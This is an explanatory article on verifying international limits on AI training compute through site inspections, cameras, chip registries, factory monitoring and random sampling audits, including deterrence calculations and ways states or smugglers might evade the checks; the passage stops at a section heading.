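# On-site verification of AI training compute: inspections, cameras, chip records and neutral inspectors

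## What must a check on AI computing establish, and why begin with inspectors and cameras?

On-site verification of AI training compute uses inspectors, cameras, seals and chip records to check whether a state or company is keeping to an agreed limit on AI training. Inspectors visit data centres and count the chips, while cameras and seals cover the time between visits. A registry lists which chips should be there. The main advantage of this approach is that it needs no new hardware inside the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that international proposals for such limits were still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage, so most evidence about how the checks would work comes from related fields, mainly export enforcement and arms control.

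A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers produce them in a training run, in which thousands of processors work through text, images or other data for weeks or months and adjust the weights a little at each step. These processors are AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, and they sit in racks in data centres, which supply the power and cooling they need. The work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. "Compute" means both the chips and the calculations. A limit on training usually caps the FLOP that may go into one model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat the size of a run as a rough stand-in for the danger of the resulting model.

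Inspectors would count chips rather than models because a trained model is a file, and its weights can be copied without anyone noticing, as Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. A chip is a physical object with a serial number that takes up space, draws power and cannot be in two places. Scher and Thiergart put the number of plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips below 20. Unlike uranium, chips give off no radiation that border guards can detect, so the comparison with nuclear material that many proposals draw holds only in part. Inspectors can easily count the chips in front of them but would have trouble finding chips kept elsewhere.

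### Three questions

Any verification regime must establish whether the declared chips are where they should be, whether their owner uses them as declared, and whether undeclared chips exist.

Answering only one of these questions is of little use. A state could leave every declared chip in its rack and train a forbidden model on those chips. It could also use all its declared chips for permitted work while training the forbidden model on a second set in an unreported building. Scher and Thiergart write that governments can be confident that nobody is secretly developing dangerous AI if they can both account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are doing something else.

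These questions also need different evidence. Counting and filming chips work well for checking where they are. These methods reveal much less about how the chips are used, because permitted and forbidden training run on the same hardware and, as Shavit notes, differ at most in code and data. For undeclared chips, inspectors have no known location to visit.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem slightly differently. They ask how to stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules, how to steer newly made chips into monitored facilities, and how to find existing chips that are outside them. Their first question covers both location and use, while the other two divide undeclared chips into new and existing ones. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals this way and found that the proposals focus mostly on facilities already under control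 and less on the chips outside. On-site inspectors appear in seven of the eight proposals and tamper-proof cameras in five.

### From a rule to a number of chips

Inspectors cannot count FLOP by looking at a building. They can count chips, so somebody has to convert the one into the other.

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at peak. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day. Chips in a real run fall short of the peak, because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Assume that they reach 40% of it, and a chip-day yields about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP. In general:

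chips needed = training limit ÷ (peak FLOP per second × 86,400 × utilisation × days)

A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The same run needs about 7,900 H100s if it is spread over a year.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chip-days at 40% utilisation | H100s for 100 days | H100s for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 290 | 79 |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | 2,900 | 790 |
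| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 7,900 |
| 10^27 | 29 million | 290,000 | 79,000 |

The 40% utilisation figure is an assumption, and it makes the inspector's job look easier because it raises the number of chips a violator would need. Shavit's calculation assumes that the chips reach their full peak, which is the cautious choice for catching a cheat. At full utilisation, a 10^26 run needs only about 11,600 H100s for 100 days. A skilled violator's true utilisation lies somewhere between 40% and 100%.

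The limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from real proposals span this whole table. Aguirre and, separately, Miotti and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^25. A 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets the ban at 10^24 and starts monitoring at 10^22, which three H100s could complete in 100 days.

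Verification gets harder as the amount of computing it must detect gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A violator of a 10^26 limit must divert or hide about one in 700 of them, and a violator of a 10^24 limit about one in 70,000. Inspectors and cameras at declared sites can still work under a lower limit because they watch each chip individually, though having more owners to cover makes their work more expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the limit falls, since a hundred H100s fit in a shipping container.

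The number of chips needed also falls over time. Scher and Thiergart use a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take roughly 1,000 in 2024. At that pace, the 29,000 chips in the example fall to about 3,200 in two years and 360 in four. Within about four years, a treaty that kept its limit at 10^26 would permit the capabilities it was written to prevent. Better chips also reduce the number needed, because each one does the work of several H100s. The problem could be less serious if governments worry only about the most capable models of the day, since those will probably still come from whoever has the most chips. An agreement might also slow the research that improves algorithms, though Koopmanschap and Barten leave open by how much.

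Distributed training, in which chips at separate sites work on one model over ordinary network links, takes roughly the same total computing but divides it among the sites. For example, Scher and Thiergart describe 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres of 5,000 each. They think a state determined to cheat would pay for this even if it made the run 30% more expensive. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the individual weights) across continents at normal internet speeds, though these models are still small and nobody knows whether the technique can keep up with the frontier. Even the possibility should change what inspectors count, because a violator could evade a rule that exempts sites with fewer than 10,000 chips by building sites with 5,000. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onward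 and inspecting them at data centres.

### Two routes to the same answer

Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech and a high-tech way to verify where AI chips are. In the low-tech version, states report which data centres hold AI chips and how many, and a registry records these reports. Inspectors then visit the data centres and look for a random sample of the registered chips. If visits would be too infrequent to catch chips being moved in and out, cameras monitor the racks and perimeter controls cover the doors.

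The high-tech route uses on-chip mechanisms, which are security features in or attached to the chip. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. Servers at known locations send the chip a challenge that only the holder of the key can answer, and they time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server.

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that physical inspections were technically feasible immediately, but that secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years off. Timing a chip's replies to check its location is easy. Protecting the chip's key is harder, and anyone who extracts it can have a different machine answer from another country. H100s contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would survive an attack by a leading state with the chip in its own laboratory. A new design would take years to develop and test,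 and rivals would need to confirm that it had no back door. The new chips would then take more than another year to become a large share of the world's stock. A secure processor fitted beside an existing chip, with both in a tamper-proof enclosure, might be ready sooner, after one to two years of development and about one more for production and fitting. But somebody would first have to find the existing chips and get physical access to them, so this option also requires inspectors.

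Scher and Thiergart judge feasibility by assuming political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they rate a measure's feasibility "high" if they know of no major technological hurdle. Location checks by timed reply also get a "high", but would take two to four years to design and introduce, against less than a year for a chip registry. The routes therefore differ mostly in time and access. Inspections need little engineering time but are hard to negotiate, since they put foreigners inside data centres. The *Summary* of the report, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in March 2026, repeats both judgements, but it isn't a second opinion because MIRI's own team wrote the original.

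Ansari's ratings, from April 2026, are more nearly independent. He sorted 20 mechanisms into four grades of readiness:

- **Currently deployable** (working prototypes or production systems exist): physical inspection of sites, and coarse monitoring of power consumption.
- **Near-term** (engineering remains, but no basic research): a chip registry, and software that locates chips by timed replies.
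- **Requires research and development**: location hardware with strong tamper resistance, on-chip counters of FLOP, and cryptographic proof of what a training run did.
- **Speculative**: schemes in which several governments must each sign before a run can start.

The grades rest on one author's reading of the published literature. Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, but he acknowledges that he did not poll experts or test anything. The top grade for inspection fits ordinary visits but not the most demanding audits, which involve short-notice access, destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring designed to expose active deception. Ansari cites Brundage and colleagues, who call that form of audit "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors without a reliable list can count chips but cannot tell whether any are missing, so in practice the deployable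 check depends on the registry, which is only near-term. Cameras inside data centres have no separate grade among the 20.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Location verification has made real progress in the almost two years since Scher and Thiergart wrote "at least two years". In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) include location checks by timed reply among measures the United States could introduce within about a year. They report a rudimentary prototype on H100s and say Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software based on the same principle, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. They cite small costs of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the server network. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that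 would require location verification on exported AI chips.

All this is aimed at smugglers, but a treaty also has to deal with states. Avellar and Grunewald list several ways around the method. An owner can route traffic indirectly to blur a chip's position, use very fast private fibre to make the chip seem closer to a server than it is, or take over one of the servers. The check also cannot locate a chip until somebody has installed it and connected it to a network. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that current chip security does not aim to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026) still described built-in location tracking as something governments could require of the next generation of chips. Older chips would stay in service, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that they will run for years with few or no hardware guarantees.

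There has been little progress in verifying how chips are used. Ansari found that nobody had fabricated the leading designs for on-chip counters or tested them against physical attack. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four.

The case for beginning with inspectors and cameras still stands, though for location it is weaker than it was in 2024. Timing is only one reason to begin with them. Shavit assumes that an owner with unlimited physical access can eventually defeat a chip's own security, and he relies on inspectors to check the chips afterwards for the damage such an attack leaves. On that view, secure chips can reduce the number of visits but not eliminate them. Avellar and Grunewald rate both on-site inspection and timed replies "high" for effectiveness in export enforcement, but they mark inspection down for its intrusiveness.

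### Why an imperfect check can still deter

Shavit models the inspected party as a "covert adversary", one that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Against such a party a check need not be certain. Suppose that undetected cheating brings a gain G, that exposure brings a loss L (sanctions, say, or a rival released from its own promise), and that the chance of exposure is p. If exposure comes early enough to stop the run, the cheat gets nothing from it, and cheating pays only when

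(1 − p) × G > p × L, that is, when p < G ÷ (G + L).

A 20% chance of exposure is enough to deter cheating if the loss from being caught is four times the gain from getting away with it, but the chance has to be 80% if the gain is four times the loss.

Deterrence also depends on when the violation is exposed. If the run has already finished, the violator has the model and can copy it, so it keeps the gain G even if it is caught. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever G > p × L, and if G is larger than L, even certain exposure does not deter it. A check on a 100-day run should therefore report within weeks.

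Some states may expect to gain enormously from a violation. Scher and Thiergart assume violators who would spend billions of dollars on evasion, and they want checks that multiply the cost of a violation by a hundred or more, though they consider weaker checks useful in combination. Avellar and Grunewald, with smugglers in mind, ask only that evasion become more expensive. The size of L is also a political question, which monitoring cannot settle. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but do not specify the response. Inspectors can give warning if a state decides to break the agreement openly rather than covertly, but they cannot prevent it.

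On-site checks could be less reliable than secure chips in two ways. They could miss violations, which lowers p in the deterrence sum, as when an inspector passes a dummy server with a genuine-looking label. They could also raise false alarms. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, the operators of a 29,000-chip cluster would remove about 130 chips a year for innocent reasons, and an inspectorate that treated each removal as a breach would soon be unwelcome. The false-alarm rate for some checks is unknown. Ansari, for example, found no published figure for how often power monitoring mistakes other computing for AI training.

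Extra visits to declared sites do not close the gap in coverage left by undeclared chips. Shavit observes that untracked chips limit how small a training run a regime can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million AI chips cannot be traced to an owner from public information. If one violator held even 3% of those chips, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days without moving any declared chips.

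## How would chips be recorded from factory to data centre?

A chip registry would record each AI chip at the factory and update its entry whenever the chip is sold, moved, repaired or destroyed. This would give inspectors a list that the operator did not write alone. AI chips have no such registry yet. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the US Drug Supply Chain Security Act as a precedent. The Act lays out steps for tracing certain prescription drugs electronically, package by package.

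### One chip's journey

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a fabrication plant (a "fab") prints many copies of the same circuit. A packaging company cuts the wafer into pieces called dies and mounts each working die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it running. After the chip passes testing, a server builder installs it in a server, often with seven others.

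According to Avellar and Grunewald, some data-centre owners buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. The rest buy through distributors, which usually sell to resellers rather than final customers. There are only a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but there are many small resellers around the world. Each extra sale adds a company that must report, often in another jurisdiction.

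| Step | Who holds the chip | Record today | Record a registry would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Fab | The fab's own production records | Signed count of wafers and working dies in each lot |
| Packaging | Packaging company | Its own production records | Dies and memory stacks received, chips made, pieces scrapped |
| Testing | Testing company | Test results | A new entry for each chip that passes; a count of rejects |
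| Server assembly | Server builder | Server serial number and parts list | Which chips went into which server |
| Distribution | Distributor | Purchase order, invoice, stock list | Transfer signed by both parties |
| Resale | Reseller | The same, in many small firms | The same, plus proof of who the buyer is |
| Shipping | Carrier | Air waybill or bill of lading, tracking data, export filing | Identifiers in each consignment, with times of departure and arrival |
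| Installation | Data-centre operator | Receiving report, internal equipment list | Site, rack and a first test of the chip's identity |
| Repair | Operator, then repairer | Fault report, return papers | Date of removal and the replacement's identifier |
| Scrapping | Recycler | Receipt | Certificate from somebody who watched the destruction |

Before the first sale, most of the records belong to the manufacturers. Fabs send the US government quarterly reports on certain chip-design customers, but these concern who the customers are. There are more records after the sale, but officials designed them for other purposes. Avellar and Grunewald point out that American export filings count everything ever shipped to a customer rather than what the customer holds now, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory.

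A chain of custody would link these records and attach a duty to each one. In Shavit's version, if a wafer, die or chip goes missing, the most recent holder is responsible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this gives every company in the chain a strong reason to detect diversion. For example, a distributor that remains liable until the reseller signs would insist on a signature before releasing the chips. Current American law is looser, since a seller is generally liable for what happens after a resale only if it knew that the buyer meant to divert the chips. Shavit's rule is weak because the last holder on record may be a shell company with no assets or staff.

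### What an entry would contain

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would register every high-performance chip at the point of manufacture and store its ownership, transfers, location and declared purpose. The draft agreement of November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks for the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in each cluster, and for the links between them. The links matter because chips need fast connections to train a large model together. A workable entry might combine these demands as follows:

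| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Serial number, and a public key that matches the secret key inside the chip |
| Chip type | Model, memory and peak FLOP per second |
| Maker | Designer, fab, packaging company and production lot |
| Owner | Legal owner, whoever controls that owner, and the operator if different |
| Site and rack | Facility, room, rack, server and position, with links to other chips |
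| Status | Installed, in transit, in store, under repair or destroyed |
| Custody events | Date, place, parties and reason for every handover |
| Signatures | Outgoing holder, incoming holder, and inspector if one was present |

Both the seller and the buyer have to sign each handover, because a seller reporting alone could keep the chips and name a buyer who never received them. Some proposals would store the entries on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which each new entry carries a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so that nobody can rewrite an old entry without being detected. This would not prevent someone from making a false entry in the first place.

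The more often holders update a chip registry, the sooner it can reveal a missing chip. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, each state would submit its first register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, which the agreement's technical body would have to approve before it went ahead. A violator, however, would divert chips without giving notice. If it did so the day after an update and immediately started a 100-day training run, the next register would be due when the run had ten days left. Unless random audits or cameras caught the diversion earlier, it might not be discovered until the model was nearly finished.

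### Printed numbers and secret keys

Most of today's paperwork relies on serial numbers printed on chips, servers and boxes. They are cheap, they work on a chip that has no power, and a warehouse clerk can scan them, but they are also easy to copy. Avellar and Grunewald describe "serial-number swapping", in which somebody moves the identifier from one chip to another, and the related trick of presenting a replica that carries the right label.

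Attestation, in which the chip answers a challenge with its secret key, is much harder to fake than a serial number. An auditor checks the answer against the public key in the registry. The challenge is a new random number each time, so a recording of an old reply is useless, and a dummy with a copied label has no key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and attestation as confirmation, which seems sensible because attestation takes much longer, as the chip must be running.

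Still, attestation proves only that the reply was signed with the chip's key. It does not show who owns the chip, and it shows where the chip is only if the reply is timed or an inspector is in the room. It also depends on the key staying secret, which is in doubt for current chips. Attestation fails at two of the steps in the table, because a chip in a shipping crate is switched off and a truly broken chip cannot sign anything. An owner who wants to pass off a working chip as scrap can therefore claim that it is too broken to respond.

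A mark on the silicon would help identify dead chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes adding a physical identifier during production but leaves open how to do this cheaply and without harming the chip.

### Who may read the registry

A complete registry would show where the world's AI chips are, including those held by armed forces, and how many each company has bought. Publishing all of it would let journalists and researchers look for errors, but it would also help thieves, commercial rivals and military planners. The United States already keeps its electronic export filings confidential for commercial and national-security reasons.

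Different readers could instead see different amounts of detail. The public might see totals for each country and chip type. Other parties to the agreement might see owners and sites, while only inspectors would see the rack and server, and only for the chips they had chosen to check. Cryptography allows a stricter version for sensitive sites. The state keeps each entry and deposits only a fingerprint of it, computed from the entry plus a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents. When inspectors draw an entry at random, the state reveals it and the inspectors recompute the fingerprint to check that the state has not substituted a different entry. The state never has to reveal the entries that inspectors do not draw.

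States have accepted disclosures at least this sensitive before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Scher and colleagues cite START I, the 1991 arms reduction treaty, which included a classified agreement for the two governments to exchange coordinates and site diagrams without making them public. This precedent may not carry over to AI, because each superpower's satellites had already found most of the other's missile bases, whereas a modest military data centre may look like any other building.

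Privacy is another reason to leave some chips out of the records. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests tracking only the chip types or volumes where individuals' privacy is less at stake. Scher and colleagues would let holdings below the equivalent of 16 H100s stay outside declared sites, provided that nobody combines them, and would ask states only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor small sales. This spares hobbyists but could make the agreement's own ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP harder to enforce. On the assumptions used earlier, such a run takes 290 H100s for 100 days, which someone could acquire in twenty purchases of 15 chips each. A 10^26 FLOP run would take more than 1,900 such purchases, which somebody would probably notice.

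### Closing the balance

With a registry in place, auditors can do what accountants do with stock:

chips produced = installed + in transit + in store + verifiably destroyed + unaccounted for

This holds for the whole world and for chips made after the registry opens. For a single state, the left side becomes opening stock + production + imports − exports. The opening stock has to come from the state's own declaration, so the sum omits any chips the state doesn't declare.

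Ansari likens the registry to nuclear material accountancy. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because they can be counted individually and every missing chip has an identifier and a last known holder. Nuclear accountants have to measure bulk material such as powders and liquids, so their records never match the measured stock exactly.

Here is an invented example. One factory makes all the chips of a certain type, each equal to an H100, and sells them worldwide. A year after the registry opens, the books look like this:

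| Invented balance | Chips |
|---|---|
| Produced | 100,000 |
| Installed | 91,200 |
| In transit | 3,100 |
| In store, including repair | 4,000 |
| Verifiably destroyed | 450 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **1,250** |

How much a 1.25% gap matters depends on the size of training run the treaty restricts. At 40% utilisation, 1,250 H100s could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in about 23 days and a 10^25 FLOP run in about 230 days, but a 10^26 FLOP run would take them more than six years.

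There are several innocent explanations. A clerk may have registered 150 eight-chip servers as single chips, which would leave 1,050 chips unrecorded. Buyers may not yet have signed for consignments they received in the last week of the year. Operators may have thrown away failed chips without a certificate; at the 0.45% annual replacement rate mentioned earlier, roughly 400 of the installed chips would fail each year. The factory may also have counted chips that later failed a final test.

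A reseller may have sold the missing chips to an undeclared site. Somebody may have stolen a consignment on the road, with or without the carrier's help. An operator may have sent working chips elsewhere and told the registry that they were lost.

The identifiers help auditors tell these apart. After a clerical error, the chips are still in their racks, where inspectors will find them on a visit. Late signatures arrive within days. Ordinary failures should be scattered across many owners, so 1,250 missing chips last held by the same reseller would look very different from 1,250 spread over 60 data centres. Shavit proposes that an international consortium investigate whenever one owner reports losing a large number of chips.

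A gap of zero would not prove compliance, however. If the factory never reported 5,000 chips, they are missing from both totals, so the totals still match. They also match if an owner lists chips as installed after they have left the building, which only a visit can reveal, or if a recycler certifies the destruction of chips it has sold. To guard against false claims of destruction, Baker suggests having inspectors present, backed by unattended cameras, or storing old chips until they are obsolete. Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus chips as working until the technical body had certified their destruction, and would forbid salvaging parts without permission.

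### Watching the factory

Because the balance depends on the production figure, inspectors need to check it without relying on the factory's own report. Baker sets out three ways to do this at a declared fab. Instruments on the chip-making machines, or on their power supply, would measure how much the machines produce. Auditors would compare the fab's purchases of raw materials with its reported output. Guards and sensors at the exits would look for undeclared shipments. Inspectors would also check the building against its floor plan, to find machines in rooms that are supposed to be empty.

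*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that floor area or the number of lithography machines (which print the circuits) could give a rougher upper limit on a fab's output. This limit would be very high, because the same production lines can make smartphone chips. A fab able to make a million AI chips might make only 100,000 and use the rest of its capacity for phone chips, or it might falsely claim to, so inspectors would have to know which designs were on the wafers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists authorised designs and a maximum number of chips among the things fab inspections could check. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have chipmakers log every batch of wafers on a tamper-proof ledger, which regulators and international teams would compare with factory output and shipping data.

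Memory shipments give inspectors a second way to count chips. Suppose that each chip in the invented example needs six stacks of HBM and that the memory makers shipped 630,000 stacks to the packaging plant. That is enough for 105,000 chips, but the plant reported 100,000. The other 30,000 stacks may be in a storeroom or may have been ruined in packaging, and inspectors can ask to see them. A plant that had hidden 5,000 chips would also have to account falsely for the 30,000 stacks in them.

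Article VI of the agreement by Scher and colleagues turns factory monitoring into an obligation. Its main provisions are:

- Monitoring begins at fabrication and covers logic chips, HBM, testing, packaging and assembly. It follows each new AI chip through sale and transfer until somebody installs it at a declared site.
- Where monitoring is not feasible or not yet in place, production of AI chips stops until it is.
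- Sales of chips between parties have a presumption of approval. Sales of chip-making equipment need a consensus of the agreement's Executive Council, because a fab can produce chips for many years after its owner leaves the treaty.
- Sales of either to outsiders have a presumption of denial.
- The Council may cap annual production, so that no party can stockpile chips and then break out.

The article leaves much of the difficulty to an annex that nobody has written yet, including the monitoring methods and the precise definitions of an AI chip and of the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed inspectors at certain factories to weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. AI chips would be harder to catch this way, because a briefcase could hold several. They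 concede that it is hard to tell a chip's function from the outside, but they also think AI chips are easy to distinguish by their large memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Both claims can be true if inspectors may see the design or open the package, which is far more intrusive than checking vehicles at the factory gate.

Baker thinks a layered system like this could be highly reliable, with some combinations of layers having at least a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation. That figure is his judgement, based on the record of similar methods in nuclear arms control, but nobody has tried the methods in a chip factory.

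### Concentrated supply, and China's own chips

Factory monitoring is plausible because so few factories make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of advanced logic at around 90% and think two or three of its plants probably make most AI chips. Packaging is now a bottleneck for frontier AI chips too, although Shavit worried in 2023 that it was more dispersed than fabrication.

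Because there are few suppliers, inspectors have few sites to visit and a secret competitor is unlikely. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab for frontier AI chips would today be too large and complex to hide. The suppliers can also serve as independent witnesses, because a packaging plant in one country receives memory from companies in another.

China is the main exception. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that its emerging domestic supply chain produces some notable AI chips, but they do not say how many. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, about 5.5%, but this count covers chips held in China and does not show how fast China produces them.

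A treaty could perfectly monitor TSMC's 90% share of production and still miss enough Chinese-made chips for a forbidden run. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 29,000 H100s. A Chinese factory could supply the equivalent within a year by making about 2,400 H100-equivalents a month, or 4,800 chips a month if they were half as fast. That yearly output would equal between 0.14% and 0.29% of the world's present stock. Under a 10^24 limit, 24 H100-equivalents a month would be enough.

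Some of the usual chokepoints are also weaker in China's case. ASML's sales records show who can make chips with EUV lithography, but Shavit sets the threshold for efficient training chips at 14 nanometres, which older machines can print. Ansari rates trade-data analysis as deployable today, but chips made in China for Chinese data centres never cross a border. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists local manufacture among the ways to evade customs analysis.

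Much then depends on whether China joins. The agreement by Scher and colleagues assumes that China leads the coalition with the United States. Inspectors would enter Chinese fabs on the same terms as TSMC's, and any fab that refused would have to stop making AI chips. A fab that admitted inspectors could still under-report its output, and this would be harder to detect in China than at TSMC. An American or Chinese auditor there can compare TSMC's output with records of memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands. As Chinese plants replace foreign memory and machines with domestic ones, more of these records come from companies under the same government as the fab, so inspectors would have to rely more on their own instruments and on watching the exits. If China stayed out, denying it exports might slow its production, but no registry would record the chips it made.

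### Why paper catches the careless

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor would use existing documents. The auditor picks a random sample of chips and checks that the export licence, purchase order, invoice and end-user statement list the same parties, quantities and destinations. The auditor then checks the carrier's tracking data, the waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving report. Language models could do much of the reading. Tracing every chip through every reseller would not be feasible, so Avellar and Grunewald confine the method mainly to direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

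They rate its effectiveness "low", and consider it meaningful on its own only against violators of low to moderate sophistication, because comparing documents works by finding contradictions. A careless smuggler might leave an invoice for 64 servers and a warehouse receipt for 56, or a delivery address that turns out to be a flat. A capable one forges the receipt, or sets up companies at both ends of the sale so that the documents agree. Digital signatures do not fix this, since if the same person controls buyer and seller, both signatures can be genuine even if the transfer never happened.

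A state can falsify chip records more thoroughly than any smuggler, since it may control the customs office, the carrier and the data centre as well as the companies. The only records that could then contradict its account would be those outside its control, such as a foreign memory maker's delivery records. A false entry would still be risky, because it commits the state to a claim that a particular chip is in a particular rack, which an inspector can check in person.

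## How would inspectors check installed chips against the registry?

Inspectors cannot examine every chip in a large data centre, so they would check a random sample of chips against their registry entries. The running example is a site that declares 100,000 H100s, in 12,500 servers of eight chips each, under an agreement that gives inspectors the right to enter.

### An audit from start to finish

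Avellar and Grunewald set out the steps of an inspection visit for American export enforcement, and an agreement between states could use most of them. Before the visit, the operator sends its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. Scher and colleagues also propose that national authorities collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server builders, so that inspectors can compare the operator's list with its suppliers' lists. Even a rough total can reveal a discrepancy before inspectors read any labels, for example if a company bought 100,000 chips but its building has room for only 20,000.

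The operator should also report every chip it has removed since the registry was last updated. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year mentioned earlier, about 110 chips would fail and leave this site in the 90 days between updates. Inspectors working from the old list could mistake them for diverted chips.

The inspecting party draws the sample only after that, because an operator that knew the sample in advance could keep those chips in place and divert others. The operator, in turn, may suspect that inspectors will pick the most secret racks and call the choice random. One solution is for each side to seal a number in an envelope. They open the envelopes together and use the sum as the starting value for an agreed random-number program, so neither side can steer the draw. After the draw, nobody moves any equipment until the inspectors have reached the last rack.

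At each rack, the inspectors find the server, compare its label and position with the registry entry, and look for signs that somebody has peeled off or replaced a sticker. They also read the chip's own number. Shavit notes that this number is often burned in and can be read by eye or through software. Reading it through software is quicker because a heat sink usually covers the chip, but the software runs on the operator's machine.

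Inspectors should then test whether the hardware works. Avellar and Grunewald include this step because the defendants in the Super Micro smuggling case allegedly used dead replicas with copied labels. Working lights and fans prove little, so a timed calculation would be a better test. For example, multiplying two matrices with 100,000 rows and columns takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. An H100 would finish in two seconds at peak speed, or five seconds at 40% of peak, while a chip a hundred times slower would need minutes. At two bytes per number, the two matrices and their product fill 60 gigabytes, so the test also shows that the memory is there. The inspectors choose the matrices and can check the answer by multiplying it by a random vector, which takes far less work than repeating the calculation.

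Inspectors photograph the equipment, with the time and place embedded in each image, and save screenshots of the matching inventory records. Their report lists the serial numbers, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and any follow-up they recommend.

Many discrepancies will be harmless. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Nvidia H100 servers in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, were available about 99.3% of the time. At that rate, about 700 of the 100,000 chips in the example would be in servers that are out of action at any time, and a sample of 300 would include about two of them. A violator could try to pass off 290 dead replicas as broken chips, because that number is well within the normal range. Inspectors therefore cannot accept a claim that a chip is broken without checking it.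 They could seal the server and return after its repair, or take the chip to a test bench.

If one chip in a sample of 300 is truly missing, a simple estimate is that about 330 are missing from the whole site. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from fewer than 10 to about 1,800, so inspectors should draw a larger sample before accusing anyone.

### Sampling in both directions

Inspectors who look for each chip listed in the registry will discover missing chips but not unregistered ones. If an operator with 100,000 registered chips brings in 1,000 unregistered ones, all the registered chips will still be in their racks and every check will succeed. To find the extra chips, inspectors have to pick chips on the data center floor and look them up in the registry. Financial auditors similarly trace stock from the ledger to the warehouse to check that it exists, and from the warehouse to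 the ledger to check that the records are complete.

The second sample should be drawn from a list of places that the operator did not compile alone. Inspectors could walk through the building with the floor plan, number every rack position and pick from those numbers. They should include positions that the operator describes as empty or as holding ordinary servers, because an operator with unregistered chips would probably put them there.

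Inspectors would have to check that each chip's number and position both match the registry. If they checked only the number, an unregistered chip with a copy of a registered chip's label would pass. The registry would list that number in a different rack, where inspectors would find a second chip with the same label.

Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a site's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. They put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. An extra 20,000 chips would add 26 megawatts, which should be obvious, but an extra 290 would add only about 0.4 megawatts, or 0.3% of the expected draw, which ordinary changes in workload could easily hide. Scher and Thiergart also warn that the comparison is difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers.

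### How many chips to check

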